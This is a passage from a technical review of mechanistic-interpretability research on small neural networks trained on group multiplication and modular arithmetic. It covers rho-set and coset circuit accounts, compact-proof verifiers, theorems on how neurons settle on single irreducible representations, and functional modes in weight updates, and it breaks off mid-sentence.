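Chughtai and colleagues say that a single embedding function, such as $r(b)$, lies in the subspace of one irrep, and Stander and colleagues say that it is constant on the cosets of a subgroup. Wu and colleagues say that it has the form $f(g) = q^\top\rho(g)\,v$, where some permutations besides the identity leave $v$ unchanged. They argue that this description of the embedding function is equivalent to the first two combined.

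One direction has a short proof. A function $f$ of this form is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(g)$, so it lies in one irrep's subspace. If $h$ leaves $v$ unchanged, then $\rho(gh)\,v = \rho(g)\rho(h)\,v = \rho(g)\,v$, so $f$ is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup $H$ of all such $h$. The neurons in Stander and colleagues' networks are associated with conjugate subgroups because $v$ and $w$ belong to the same rho-set, and whenever some $\rho(g)$ maps one vector to another, the subgroups that leave them unchanged are conjugate.

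Conversely, suppose $f$ lies in one irrep's subspace and is constant on the left cosets of $H$. Averaging over each coset leaves $f$ unchanged, but it removes every part of the irrep except the vectors that $H$ fixes. If those vectors all lie on one line, only a single $v$ is left, and $f$ has the required form. This holds for the subgroups that keep one object in place, and for $F_{20}$ in its five-dimensional irrep.

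Wu and colleagues state the equivalence for every subgroup, but it can fail without this condition. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be two lists of five numbers that each sum to zero and are not proportional to each other, and let $f(g) = a_{g(4)} + b_{g(5)}$, where $g(4)$ and $g(5)$ are the positions to which $g$ moves the fourth and fifth objects. This function lies in the standard irrep's subspace and is constant on the cosets of the subgroup of six permutations that keep both objects in place, but no single $q$ and $v$ can produce it. This matters little for the trained networks, because Wu and colleagues measured the rank-one form directly.

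Neither of the two earlier conditions implies the other. The standard character, which counts the objects a permutation leaves in place and subtracts one, lies in one irrep's subspace. But it takes its largest value only at the identity, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. Conversely, take the function that is 1 on the eight symmetries of a square whose corners are four of the five objects, and 0 on all other permutations. It is constant on the cosets of that subgroup but has components in four irreps: the trivial one, the standard one and both five-dimensional ones.

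For a single embedding function, the two earlier findings together already imply everything in the rho-set account. The account's new content is how the output weights follow from the input weights, how the neurons cover all the pairs, and how they share one $q$. As in Stander and colleagues' account, the neurons in the hidden layer compare numbers, and no step multiplies two matrices. As in Chughtai and colleagues' account, each neuron uses only one irrep, which the coset account could not explain. The size of the rho-set may help explain why networks learn some irreps more often than others.

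### Explanations as compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method assumes that someone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. A researcher turns the explanation into a program, called a verifier, which reads the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. A record of the verifier's run is a proof of that bound, so a faster verifier gives a shorter proof.

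Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns zero, which is a valid but useless lower bound on accuracy. The other, brute force, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. A good explanation should let a verifier compute a bound close to the exact figure in less time than brute force. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging work in mechanistic interpretability, therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

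Gross and colleagues first tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Brute force took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof that used part of their explanation took about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy. A shorter proof took about $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed only 70 per cent.

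For a network trained on $S_5$, the rho-set verifier takes labels that assign an irrep and vectors to each neuron. It then works in four steps.

1. It checks that the vectors form rho-sets and share one $q$, and builds an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because of bi-equivariance, one input pair is enough.
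3. For each input pair, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of those right.

Wrong labels can weaken the bound but cannot raise it above the true accuracy. For a fixed number of neurons, the running time grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force.

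The result gives more information about the weights than an accuracy score does, because the verifier compares the trained weights with idealised ones. A high bound shows that the trained weights are close to those of a working rho-set circuit.

### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, each with 128 hidden neurons. The rho-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. The lower bound on accuracy averaged 50.4 per cent because about half the networks had bounds close to 100 per cent and most of the others had a bound of zero.

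The time saved is of no practical use on a table with 14,400 entries, and the 0.75 seconds covers checking an explanation but not finding the labels it depends on. Wu and colleagues describe the clustering as the most fragile part of finding those labels. They ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Choosing the labels this way doesn't undermine the guarantees.

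When they inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found two ways in which networks depart from the account:

- In some networks, $q$ varies from neuron to neuron, so the change of variables fails. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.
- In others, some pairs of vectors have no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral with waves at a limited number of phases.

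Fifty-five of the 100 networks showed neither departure, and their average bound was 91.7 per cent. This figure somewhat overstates how well the account works, because Wu and colleagues identified the departures by looking at failures. A safer summary is that the account explains about half of the networks well. When Wu and colleagues replaced the trained weights with the idealised ones in the networks without a known departure, the loss fell in every case. This is good evidence that the deviations from the formulas are noise and not part of the mechanism.

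In all 100 networks, the neurons kept to single irreps and concentrated on cosets, as both earlier descriptions say. These two properties are therefore not enough to show that a network uses the complete rho-set circuit.

The account also fits networks trained on some other groups less well. One of the two departures occurred in 48 per cent of 100 networks trained on $S_4$ and in 78 per cent of 100 trained on $A_5$, although some networks for both groups still had useful bounds. Wu and colleagues observed that missing pairs are more common when the rho-sets are large relative to the group. They could not obtain meaningful bounds on the loss, which depends on a network's confidence as well as its answers.

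Groups whose irreps need complex matrices are harder still. When Wu and colleagues rewrote such irreps with real numbers, the coefficient matrices had rank two, not one, for complex irreps and rank four for quaternionic ones. They suggest that in the complex case the network runs the same algorithm with complex numbers, but have tested this only in preliminary work. Small rho-sets are also impossible for the 12 quaternionic irreps of the dicyclic group that rule out exact coset neurons. Each rho-set would have 104 members, and a full circuit would need 10,816 neurons.

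### Why a bound of zero proves little

Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier based on the coset account, and it returned a bound of zero in every experiment. The coset account specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not the size of their sum otherwise or the exact output weights. The verifier had to use worst-case values for everything left unspecified, which made the possible error larger than the correct answer's margin over the others. Removing the output bias, which the coset account doesn't cover, didn't change the bound.

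Wu and colleagues caution that a zero bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. They may have made worse assumptions than necessary, and because there is no fixed procedure for turning an informal explanation into a program, someone who favours the coset account might write a better one. Filling in the missing values can turn a coset circuit into a rho-set circuit, as in the 50-neuron scheme, so the zero bound probably means the coset account is incomplete rather than false.

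Gross and colleagues had a related difficulty with their own transformers. When they slightly simplified each of several matrices, the real error stayed small. But a proof must allow for the worst way the small errors could combine, and this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The proof therefore guaranteed almost nothing, even though the explanation behind it was largely correct.

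The problem becomes worse in larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle to scaling the method. It outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, which describes activations in several layers with one shared set of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds were informative for individual layers but not for the whole model, so for now compact proofs are a strict test only for very small networks.

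### What the interventions could not establish

Stander and colleagues supported the coset account by altering their trained networks, for example by reversing signs or replacing the ReLU. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, exact cosets cannot explain these networks. The table gives averages over all 128.

| What they changed | Accuracy | Loss |
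|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swapped the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reversed the sign of the left input | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reversed the sign of the right input | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reversed both signs | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replaced ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Added noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Added noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
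| Added noise with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The networks had higher baseline losses because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time, but every large effect is in the same direction as on $S_5$. Swapping the embeddings still makes accuracy collapse, because the network stores its two inputs differently. The coset explanation for this harm on $S_5$ was that the swap mixes up left and right cosets, but that can't be the cause here because the two are the same under addition modulo 53.

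A supporter of the coset account could reply that these networks use approximate cosets, as McCracken and colleagues argue, so we should expect similar results. But the supporter would then have to give up the claim that the interventions support exact cosets in particular. Networks with quite different internal structure can pass the same tests if their neurons cancel in a similar way.

Levine states the usual view that only an intervention can prove that a network uses a feature found in its activations. The results modulo 53 are consistent with this. Stander and colleagues' interventions show that their networks depend on the cancellation between the left and right inputs. An intervention can also refute an explanation whose prediction fails, but these interventions can't show why the inputs cancel, because the rival explanations predict the same outcome.

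## How training leads a neuron to one irreducible representation

The coset and rho-set accounts differ over how neurons work together, but both build on the finding that each hidden neuron's weights carry a single irrep after training. The task doesn't require this. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that adds correctly modulo a prime although its weights are not sparse in the Fourier transform. The pattern must therefore come from training, and three research teams have tried to derive it. Nearly all their proofs concern the weights of networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU.

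### Competition between frequencies in modular addition

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. They used the full table and, because the order of the inputs doesn't matter, gave both inputs the same weights. Each neuron ended up with one frequency $k$. With $w = 2\pi k/23$, its weights were very close to

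$$l(a) = \alpha\cos(wa+\varphi), \qquad r(b) = \alpha\cos(wb+\varphi), \qquad u(c) = \beta\cos(wc+\psi)$$

All 11 frequencies appeared among the neurons, and within each frequency the input phases $\varphi$ covered the circle almost evenly. Each neuron's output phase $\psi$ was twice its input phase, a relation that He and colleagues call phase alignment. For a neuron that squares its input, this happens because the square of $l(a)+r(b)$ contains a wave in $a+b$ with phase $2\varphi$, and the output weights match this wave best when they have the same phase.

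A test on the trained network suggests that squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With the cube or no activation function, it fell to about 4 per cent, the chance level. Only the even part of ReLU matters here, as in the $S_5$ networks that Stander and colleagues altered.

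To explain how a neuron reaches this state, He and colleagues start from very small random weights, which contain every frequency. All logits are then close to zero, and each neuron's weights change almost as if the other neurons weren't there. The frequencies within a neuron don't affect one another either. Writing $D$ for the misalignment $2\varphi-\psi$ and $p$ for the modulus, each frequency approximately follows

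$$\dot\alpha = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \dot\beta = p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \dot D = -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

where the dots denote rates of change. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start out equal, the last equation moves $D$ towards zero from either side. As long as $D$ is more than a quarter turn, $\cos D$ is negative and the wave shrinks. Once $D$ is small, the wave grows, and it grows faster the larger it already is.

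This makes small initial differences decisive. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron are already aligned and $\alpha^2 = 2\beta^2$ for both, a relation that the equations preserve. Then $\beta$ grows at the rate $2p\beta^2$. If $\beta$ starts 10 per cent larger for one frequency, then under these equations it grows without limit in the time the other takes to grow elevenfold. The equations hold only while the weights are small, so real growth levels off, but by then one frequency dominates the neuron.

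He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the outcome. They prove that if all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability. Their later paper on general groups proves that if all phases start aligned, the frequency with the largest magnitude dominates. For ordinary random weights, where both vary, the evidence comes from simulations, in which a large initial magnitude and a small misalignment both help a frequency dominate.

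With ReLU, even a neuron that starts with a single frequency picks up small components at multiples of that frequency. The strength of these components in the gradient falls with the square of the multiple.

The competition also takes longer when the network is trained on only part of the table. He et al. trained a network on 75 per cent of the sums with strong weight decay. After 2,200 steps it had memorised its training pairs, and each neuron favoured one frequency but still had noise at others. Test accuracy was about 70 per cent, only because the network treats $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike. It failed on every sum that was missing from the training set in both orders. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and most of the improvement on unseen sums came before step 10,000.

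### An energy that favours a single irrep

A second paper by He and colleagues, from June 2026, extends the argument to every finite group. The frequencies become irreps, and the magnitude and phase of a wave become a matrix of Fourier coefficients. Each neuron again has three functions on the group, $l$, $r$ and $u$, and its squared input is

$$\big(l(a)+r(b)\big)^2 = l(a)^2 + r(b)^2 + 2\,l(a)\,r(b)$$

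While the logits are small, training raises the logit of the right answer relative to the average of all answers. The term $l(a)^2$ can't contribute to this. For a fixed $a$, the product $ab$ runs through the whole group as $b$ varies, so on average this term raises the right answer no more than any other. The same goes for $r(b)^2$. Only the last term matters, and its average effect on the right answer depends on

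$$\frac{1}{|G|^2}\sum_{a,b} l(a)\,r(b)\,u(ab) = \sum_{\rho} d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat u(\rho)^*\,\hat r(\rho)\,\hat l(\rho)\big)$$

where the star means transposing a matrix and taking complex conjugates. He and colleagues call the right-hand side, without the trivial irrep, the neuron's energy. Under their assumptions, training changes the weights in the direction that raises this energy fastest.

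No term in the energy combines two different irreps, and each term is a product of three coefficient matrices. That is why mixtures are unstable. The three functions have a fixed total length, so weight that goes to one irrep is lost to the others. Suppose a neuron divides its squared length between two irreps, with a share $s$ in one and $1-s$ in the other, for all three functions. Its energy then has the form

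$$c_1\,s^{3/2} + c_2\,(1-s)^{3/2}$$

If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are equal, an even split gives 71 per cent of the energy of either irrep alone. This balance point is unstable because any small shift to one side raises the energy, and training amplifies the shift. The energy curve has the same shape for unequal $c_1$ and $c_2$, so no mixture of this kind is stable. Two independent directions within one irrep's coefficient matrix compete in the same way, which leaves a matrix of rank one.

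The full proof covers every point where training could stop. At some of these points, the neuron has positive energy but mixes irreps or has a coefficient matrix of higher rank. He and colleagues show that each such point has a direction in which the energy rises, and that a random start leads to one of them with probability zero. Training can stop at a point with negative energy only if the three functions start with exactly equal weight in every irrep, which also has probability zero.

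The theorem follows by elimination. With probability one, each neuron ends with a single non-trivial irrep and its complex conjugate, and the coefficient matrices of $l$, $r$ and $u$ all have rank one. They are also aligned, meaning that each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two, for example

$$\hat u(\rho) \propto \hat r(\rho)\,\hat l(\rho)$$

For modular addition, the matrices are single complex numbers, and the relation reduces to phase alignment, where the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

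Wu and colleagues had measured both properties in ReLU networks trained on $S_5$. The theorem explains the irreps in the weights and reproduces their formula for a single neuron, with two outer vectors $v$ and $w$ and an inner vector $q$ that the two inputs share. But the energy depends only on the lengths of these vectors, not their directions, so the theorem doesn't explain why $v$ and $w$ belong to a small rho-set or why the neuron is constant on cosets.

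### Assumptions and experiments

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The neurons square their inputs.
- The network trains on the complete multiplication table.
- The functions $l$, $r$ and $u$ keep a fixed length, so only their directions change. A second stage of training changes only the overall scale of each neuron.
- The logits are so small that a simpler expression can stand in for the loss.

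He and colleagues' paper on modular addition reports that networks that square their inputs often train badly if lengths are not fixed, because a few neurons outgrow the rest. The small-logit assumption leaves a gap in the proof. The theorem describes what happens as training time goes to infinity under the simplified loss, but He and colleagues bound the difference from the real loss only over a finite time, and their bound grows exponentially.

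An experiment tested the theorem on a non-abelian group of 21 elements, generated by $x$ and $y$ with $x^7 = y^3 = 1$ and $yxy^{-1} = x^2$. In the 20 neurons shown, each neuron's weights concentrated on one irrep and its conjugate. The measure of alignment approached 1, the ratio of the second singular value to the first in the coefficient matrices fell towards zero, and accuracy reached 100 per cent. The experiment tests rank and alignment well, but it is a weak test of which irrep a neuron converges to, because each neuron had only two options apart from the trivial irrep, a conjugate pair of dimension 1 and a conjugate pair of dimension 3.

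They also trained 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 15. The neurons divided about evenly among the seven conjugate pairs of frequencies. For addition modulo 30, one of the 29 non-trivial frequencies is its own conjugate, and neurons that learned it had a plus or minus sign instead of a phase.

The best evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on these assumptions comes from earlier work by Chughtai and colleagues. Every active neuron in their main $S_5$ network carried a single irrep, although the network used ReLU, was trained on part of the group's multiplication table, and had weights of varying length.

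### Margin maximisation

Morwani and colleagues reached a similar result without following the training process. They studied a network's margin, which is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. Larger weights give a larger margin, so they asked which network has the largest margin for a given total size of weights. This is relevant to training because of a known theorem that the network minimising the loss plus a penalty on large weights approaches the maximum margin as the penalty becomes very small.

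For addition modulo a prime $p$, in any maximum-margin network with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, each neuron provably has a single frequency and aligned phases, and every frequency appears in the network. A corresponding result has also been proved for groups whose irreps are all real, where each neuron carries one irrep and the network as a whole uses every irrep except the trivial one. This result requires a condition on the group's characters, which $S_5$ satisfies.

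The proof uses an unusual measure of the size of a network's weights. It cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector and adds the results. In experiments on arithmetic modulo 71, networks trained with this measure as a penalty put nearly 100 per cent of each neuron's weight on one frequency, compared with about 90 per cent for ReLU networks trained with an ordinary penalty.

For a single neuron, Morwani et al. maximise an expression that equals the energy in the June theorem up to a constant. He et al. explain this match by showing that, while the weights are small, minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average margin. The two derivations are therefore not independent, and both rely on the product $l(a)\,r(b)$ that comes from squaring. The margin argument characterises the best possible network but doesn't show that training finds it, and the energy argument describes how each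 neuron changes during training but treats each one separately.

### Learning irreps one at a time

Marchetti and colleagues study a harder task, in which a network receives $k$ group elements in sequence and predicts their product. They assume near-zero initial weights, a degree-$k$ polynomial activation function and a squared-error loss. Most neurons then stay close to zero for a long time while their directions slowly change. When some neurons reach a useful direction, they grow quickly and the loss drops. The process then repeats with the remaining error.

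Each drop corresponds to one irrep, together with its conjugate. The next irrep is the one, among those not yet learned, with the highest value of

$$\frac{\|\hat x(\rho)\|^{k+1}}{(C_\rho\, d_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that encodes the group elements, $\|\hat x(\rho)\|$ is the largest singular value of its coefficient matrix for $\rho$, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. For one-hot inputs the numerator is the same for all non-trivial irreps, so the network should learn low-dimensional irreps first. For the group of symmetries of a triangle, the two-dimensional irrep's score is 0.71 times the sign irrep's when $k = 2$, but only 0.25 times when $k = 5$. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on this group for $k$ from 2 to 5, and the delay between learning the two irreps grew with $k$ as predicted.

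They describe this ordering as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues had rejected. For $S_5$, the rule ranks the sign irrep first but gives the two four-dimensional irreps the same score, so it doesn't predict which of those two a network will learn. This is consistent with Chughtai and colleagues' four $S_5$ transformers, which all learned the sign irrep but split evenly between the two four-dimensional ones. However, four networks is a very small sample, and the rule doesn't formally cover ties.

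### Which irreps a network learns

Chughtai and colleagues also trained $S_5$ networks with one hidden layer from 50 random seeds. Most learned the sign and standard irreps, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues attribute such preferences to the size of each irrep's smallest rho-set. A full circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard irrep but 100 for standard times sign, whose smallest rho-set has ten vectors.

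In their June paper, by contrast, He and colleagues found that more neurons in wide networks trained on $S_4$ settled on the higher-dimensional irreps, even though these have a lower maximum energy. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which give a higher-dimensional irrep a larger coefficient matrix on average, and to training, which amplifies this advantage. The explanation is plausible, but the result has not been proved for non-abelian groups.

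The table compares the relevant quantities for $S_5$. The maximum energy is also Marchetti and colleagues' score for one-hot inputs and two factors. The last column follows from Morwani and colleagues' requirement of $2d^3$ neurons per irrep.

| Irrep of $S_5$ | Maximum energy relative to sign | Share of random weights | Neurons for a rho-set circuit | Neurons for maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
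| sign | 1 | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| standard | 0.50 | 13% | 25 | 128 |
| standard times sign | 0.50 | 13% | 100 | 128 |
| five-dimensional, with a rho-set of 6 | 0.45 | 21% | 36 | 250 |
| five-dimensional, with a rho-set of 10 | 0.45 | 21% | 100 | 250 |
| six-dimensional | 0.41 | 30% | 400 | 432 |

The six-dimensional irrep has the largest share of the random weights, but its smallest rho-set has 20 vectors, and a full circuit would need 400 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had 128, so width is probably the main reason for the conflict. In the June theorem, each neuron converges to an irrep independently of the others, so it can converge to the six-dimensional one even if there are too few other neurons to complete the circuit. In a narrow network with weight decay, such a neuron would do little to reduce the loss, and its weights would probably shrink.

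Morwani and colleagues' experiment on $S_5$ supports this explanation. Their theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons for this group. Their network, which squared its inputs, used all the non-trivial irreps, with more neurons for those of higher dimension. The absence of the six-dimensional irrep is therefore not a property of $S_5$ itself.

Several other differences could contribute. Unlike He and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues used ReLU and weight decay, and trained on only part of the multiplication table. Their networks also have two successive matrices before the ReLU. Weight decay on both matrices favours a low-rank product, which puts high-dimensional irreps at a disadvantage. None of these papers varies the differences one at a time. Training a wide ReLU network on $S_5$ with and without weight decay would be a useful test.

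He and colleagues count the neurons that settle on each irrep, while Marchetti and colleagues record when each irrep appears in the network's function. A low-dimensional irrep could therefore appear first and still end up with fewer neurons than a later one. Marchetti and colleagues also assume that the neurons that grow next have found the highest-scoring irrep, but in the June theorem every irrep is a stable end point, so a neuron can stay with one that scores lower.

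Rho-set size doesn't fully explain which irreps networks learn either. It favours one of the five-dimensional irreps over standard times sign, but two of the four transformers learned standard times sign. Transformers may build their circuits differently.

### What the theorem implies about location

After training, one can read each neuron's irrep from its weights, and in that sense the irrep has a location. But the hidden neurons are interchangeable before training, and only their random starting weights determine which neuron learns which irrep, so the assignment changes with the seed.

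A single neuron also can't produce the answer. For modular addition with squaring, a neuron with frequency $k$ and phase $\varphi$ adds to the logit of $c$ an amount proportional to

$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big[\cos w(a+b-c) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos\big(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi\big)\Big]$$

Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, and they cancel when the network sums neurons whose phases cover the circle evenly. If all frequencies are present in equal strength, the summed output has a peak at $a+b$ and two false peaks, half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$.

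He and colleagues measured how much this cancellation matters by building 128-neuron networks for arithmetic modulo 23 and setting the frequencies and phases themselves. With all 11 frequencies and evenly spread phases, the loss was $7.4 \times 10^{-15}$. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from uniform guessing, although every neuron still had a single frequency and aligned phases. With evenly spread phases but only one frequency, the loss was 1.64.

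Tian's *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* constructs exact solutions for abelian groups with only four or six neurons per frequency. About 95 per cent of the solutions that gradient descent found in its experiments had this structure. One 20-neuron network trained to add modulo 7 had exactly six neurons for each of the three frequencies.

The June theorem shows what each neuron carries, but for non-abelian groups there is no proof that the neurons together give the right answer. He and colleagues' proof covers only abelian groups in which no non-trivial irrep is its own conjugate. It doesn't cover $S_5$, which is non-abelian and in which every irrep is its own conjugate.

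Irreps can also stay separate across several steps of a computation. Marchetti and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, on pairs of numbers under modular addition. The matrix that carries information from one step to the next became approximately block-diagonal, with one block of neurons per irrep. Here too, an irrep can be located in a block of neurons but not in an individual neuron.

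## Functional modes found in weight updates

The theorems of He and colleagues describe how each neuron changes individually during training. In the April 2026 paper on functional modes, Xu instead studied how all the attention weights of a transformer change together. The evidence for the modes comes from weights and activations, not from the logits.

Xu trained 36 two-layer transformers, each with about 290,000 parameters, on half of the table for an operation modulo 97. They covered six operations with three random seeds each, with and without weight decay. With weight decay, the networks for $a+b$, $a-b$, $ab$ and $a^2+b^2$ generalised. Those for $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$ did not, and Xu used them as controls.

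### From weight updates to a frequency

For a network trained on addition, the method has six steps.

1. Subtract the attention weights at each step from those at the next. Each difference, or update, is a list of 131,072 numbers. Collect 20 successive updates.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the 20 updates. This gives directions in the space of weights, ordered by how much of the movement each accounts for. The few leading directions that stand apart form the spectral edge, and the others form the bulk.
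3. Shift the attention weights along one direction $v_k$ by a distance $\varepsilon$, equal to 0.5 per cent of the length of the whole attention-weight vector $\theta$.
4. Run the original and the shifted network on every pair $(a,b)$ and record the squared change in the hidden state $h$, the 128 activations at the first input position after both layers:

$$f_k(a,b) = \big\|\,h(a,b;\theta+\varepsilon v_k) - h(a,b;\theta)\,\big\|^2$$

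5. Average $f_k$ over all pairs with the same $a+b$, which leaves 97 numbers.
6. Take the Fourier transform of these numbers and find the share of the power at the strongest of the 48 frequencies.

If $f_k$ varies over the inputs in a way that follows the algebra of the task, Xu calls the result a functional mode.

Step 4 records a change in the hidden state, not in the output. Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes these transformers as using a normalisation step and a linear map to turn the 128 activations into 97 logits. The normalisation brings every hidden state to a standard size, so a shift that only lengthens the hidden state raises $f_k$ without changing any logit. Because the output has only 97 dimensions, a small change to the hidden state also leaves the logits unchanged in at least 31 independent directions.

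Xu's ranking in step 2 uses only how far the weights moved. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) also extracts directions from recorded weight updates, but computes how much each one changes the network's output. In tasks ranging from fitting a sine curve to language modelling, a few directions accounted for most of the change in output, and they were not necessarily the ones along which the weights moved furthest.

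It is also unclear how many training steps each update covers. According to the earlier paper, Xu logged the attention weights every 100 steps. If the functional-mode analysis used the same logs, its 20 updates span 2,000 steps, while an addition network generalised after about 2,900 steps.

### How many directions stand apart

Xu tracked the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the updates' Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the 20 updates, to show that the edge forms when a network generalises. This gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 networks that generalised, and comparably in only 1 of the 24 others. But 18 of those 24 had no weight decay, so comparing them with the 12 can't separate the effect of generalising from the effect of weight decay. The other six had weight decay and failed to generalise, and they include the one network where the gap shrank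 comparably.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) placed the edge where the ratio between successive singular values is largest, and found two or three leading directions in language models. The functional-mode paper uses a weighted version of this rule and treats three directions as the edge. But a companion study, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), reports that for the same four operations and three seeds, with a window of 10 updates, the weighted rule gave a single direction in 9 of 12 networks by the end of training. By this count, $v_2$ and $v_3$ belong to the bulk in those nine networks, which include all four with seed 42, the seed used for the published Fourier spectra.

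A later experiment shows that networks can generalise without this kind of signature. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 71 and looked for a sharp rise in the ratio between the second and third eigenvalues. The rise appeared in all 15 networks whose neurons square their inputs, typically 35 epochs after accuracy on unseen sums reached 99 per cent. It appeared in none of the 15 ReLU networks, although they also generalised.

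Window length also mattered. The detector fired in every control network trained without weight decay when the window covered 5 or 10 updates, but in none when it covered 20 or 30. This detector differs from the measure of gap decline, so its false alarms don't apply directly to that measure, but they are a reason to distrust results from short windows.

### Addition and multiplication

For addition, the three leading directions peaked at frequencies 26, 26 and 25, with 33, 16 and 40 per cent of the power. Xu describes this as a collapse to a single mode at a frequency of about 25 or 26, but the peaks are evidence of two favoured frequencies, because 25 and 26 are different irreps. Being adjacent doesn't make them related, since relabelling every $x$ as $2x$ modulo 97 preserves the addition table but turns frequencies 25 and 26 into 36 and 13.

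Multiplication needs a change of coordinates first, one that turns it into addition. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of a single number, called a primitive root. Modulo 7, one such number is 3:

| Power of 3 | $3^0$ | $3^1$ | $3^2$ | $3^3$ | $3^4$ | $3^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the discrete logarithm of the value, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 5 has logarithm 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo 6. For example, the logarithms of 2 and 5 add up to 7, which is 1 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 1 is 3. This matches direct multiplication, since 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. Zero has no logarithm, so it has to be left out.

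For multiplication modulo 97, Xu used the primitive root 5 and grouped the input pairs by the sum of their logarithms modulo 96. Under the ordinary grouping, by $ab$ modulo 97, no leading direction had more than 11 per cent of its power at any one frequency, and the peaks were scattered. Under the new grouping, all three leading directions peaked at frequency 29, and the share for $v_1$ rose from 5.4 to 32 per cent. When Xu applied logarithms to the addition network, where they don't match the operation, the shares fell to between a fifth and a third of their former values.

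This comparison is the strongest result in the paper. Xu used the same trained network and weight shift in both cases and changed only the order of the answers. A flaw that produced high peaks under any grouping would not have favoured the right group for each task.

### Subtraction and the sum of squares

| Task | Pairs grouped by | Peak frequencies | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | $a+b$ | 26, 26, 25 | 0.40 |
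| $ab$ | sum of discrete logarithms | 29, 29, 29 | 0.32 |
| $a-b$ | $a-b$ | 16, 6, 32 | 0.19 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | five different groupings | no dominant one | 0.15 |

The results for subtraction modulo 97 differed from those for addition, although both operations use the same group. Each leading direction had its own peak, and the average share of 0.16 was no higher than in the bulk. Xu reports this as a negative result.

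For $a^2+b^2$, Xu tried five sets of coordinates, including one based on the factorisation

$$a^2+b^2 = (a+22b)(a-22b) \pmod{97}$$

which works because $22^2$ is −1 modulo 97. None gave a dominant frequency. Xu then tested whether the network combines addition and multiplication, as in $a^2+b^2 = (a+b)^2 - 2ab$. The test predicted the change in the hidden state from waves in $a+b$, waves in the discrete logarithm of $ab$, and products of the two. Without the products, the prediction explained 3 to 4 per cent of the variance, and with them it explained 15 to 16 per cent.

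The products raised the explained variance by 12 percentage points for this task, which needs combining, and by about 10 for the tasks in the same table that don't. For addition, it rose from 18–31 to 29–40 per cent, and for multiplication from 12–27 to 23–37 per cent. Because the gains are similar, the products probably help mainly by adding many more features to the fit, rather than by helping specifically with this task, as Xu argues.

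### Comparing the peaks with chance

Xu compares each share with 0.021, the average share when the power is spread evenly over all frequencies, and so describes 0.40 as 19 times the baseline. But 0.40 is the share of the strongest frequency, and the strongest of 48 is above average even in noise. If the 97 averages were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the largest share would on average be

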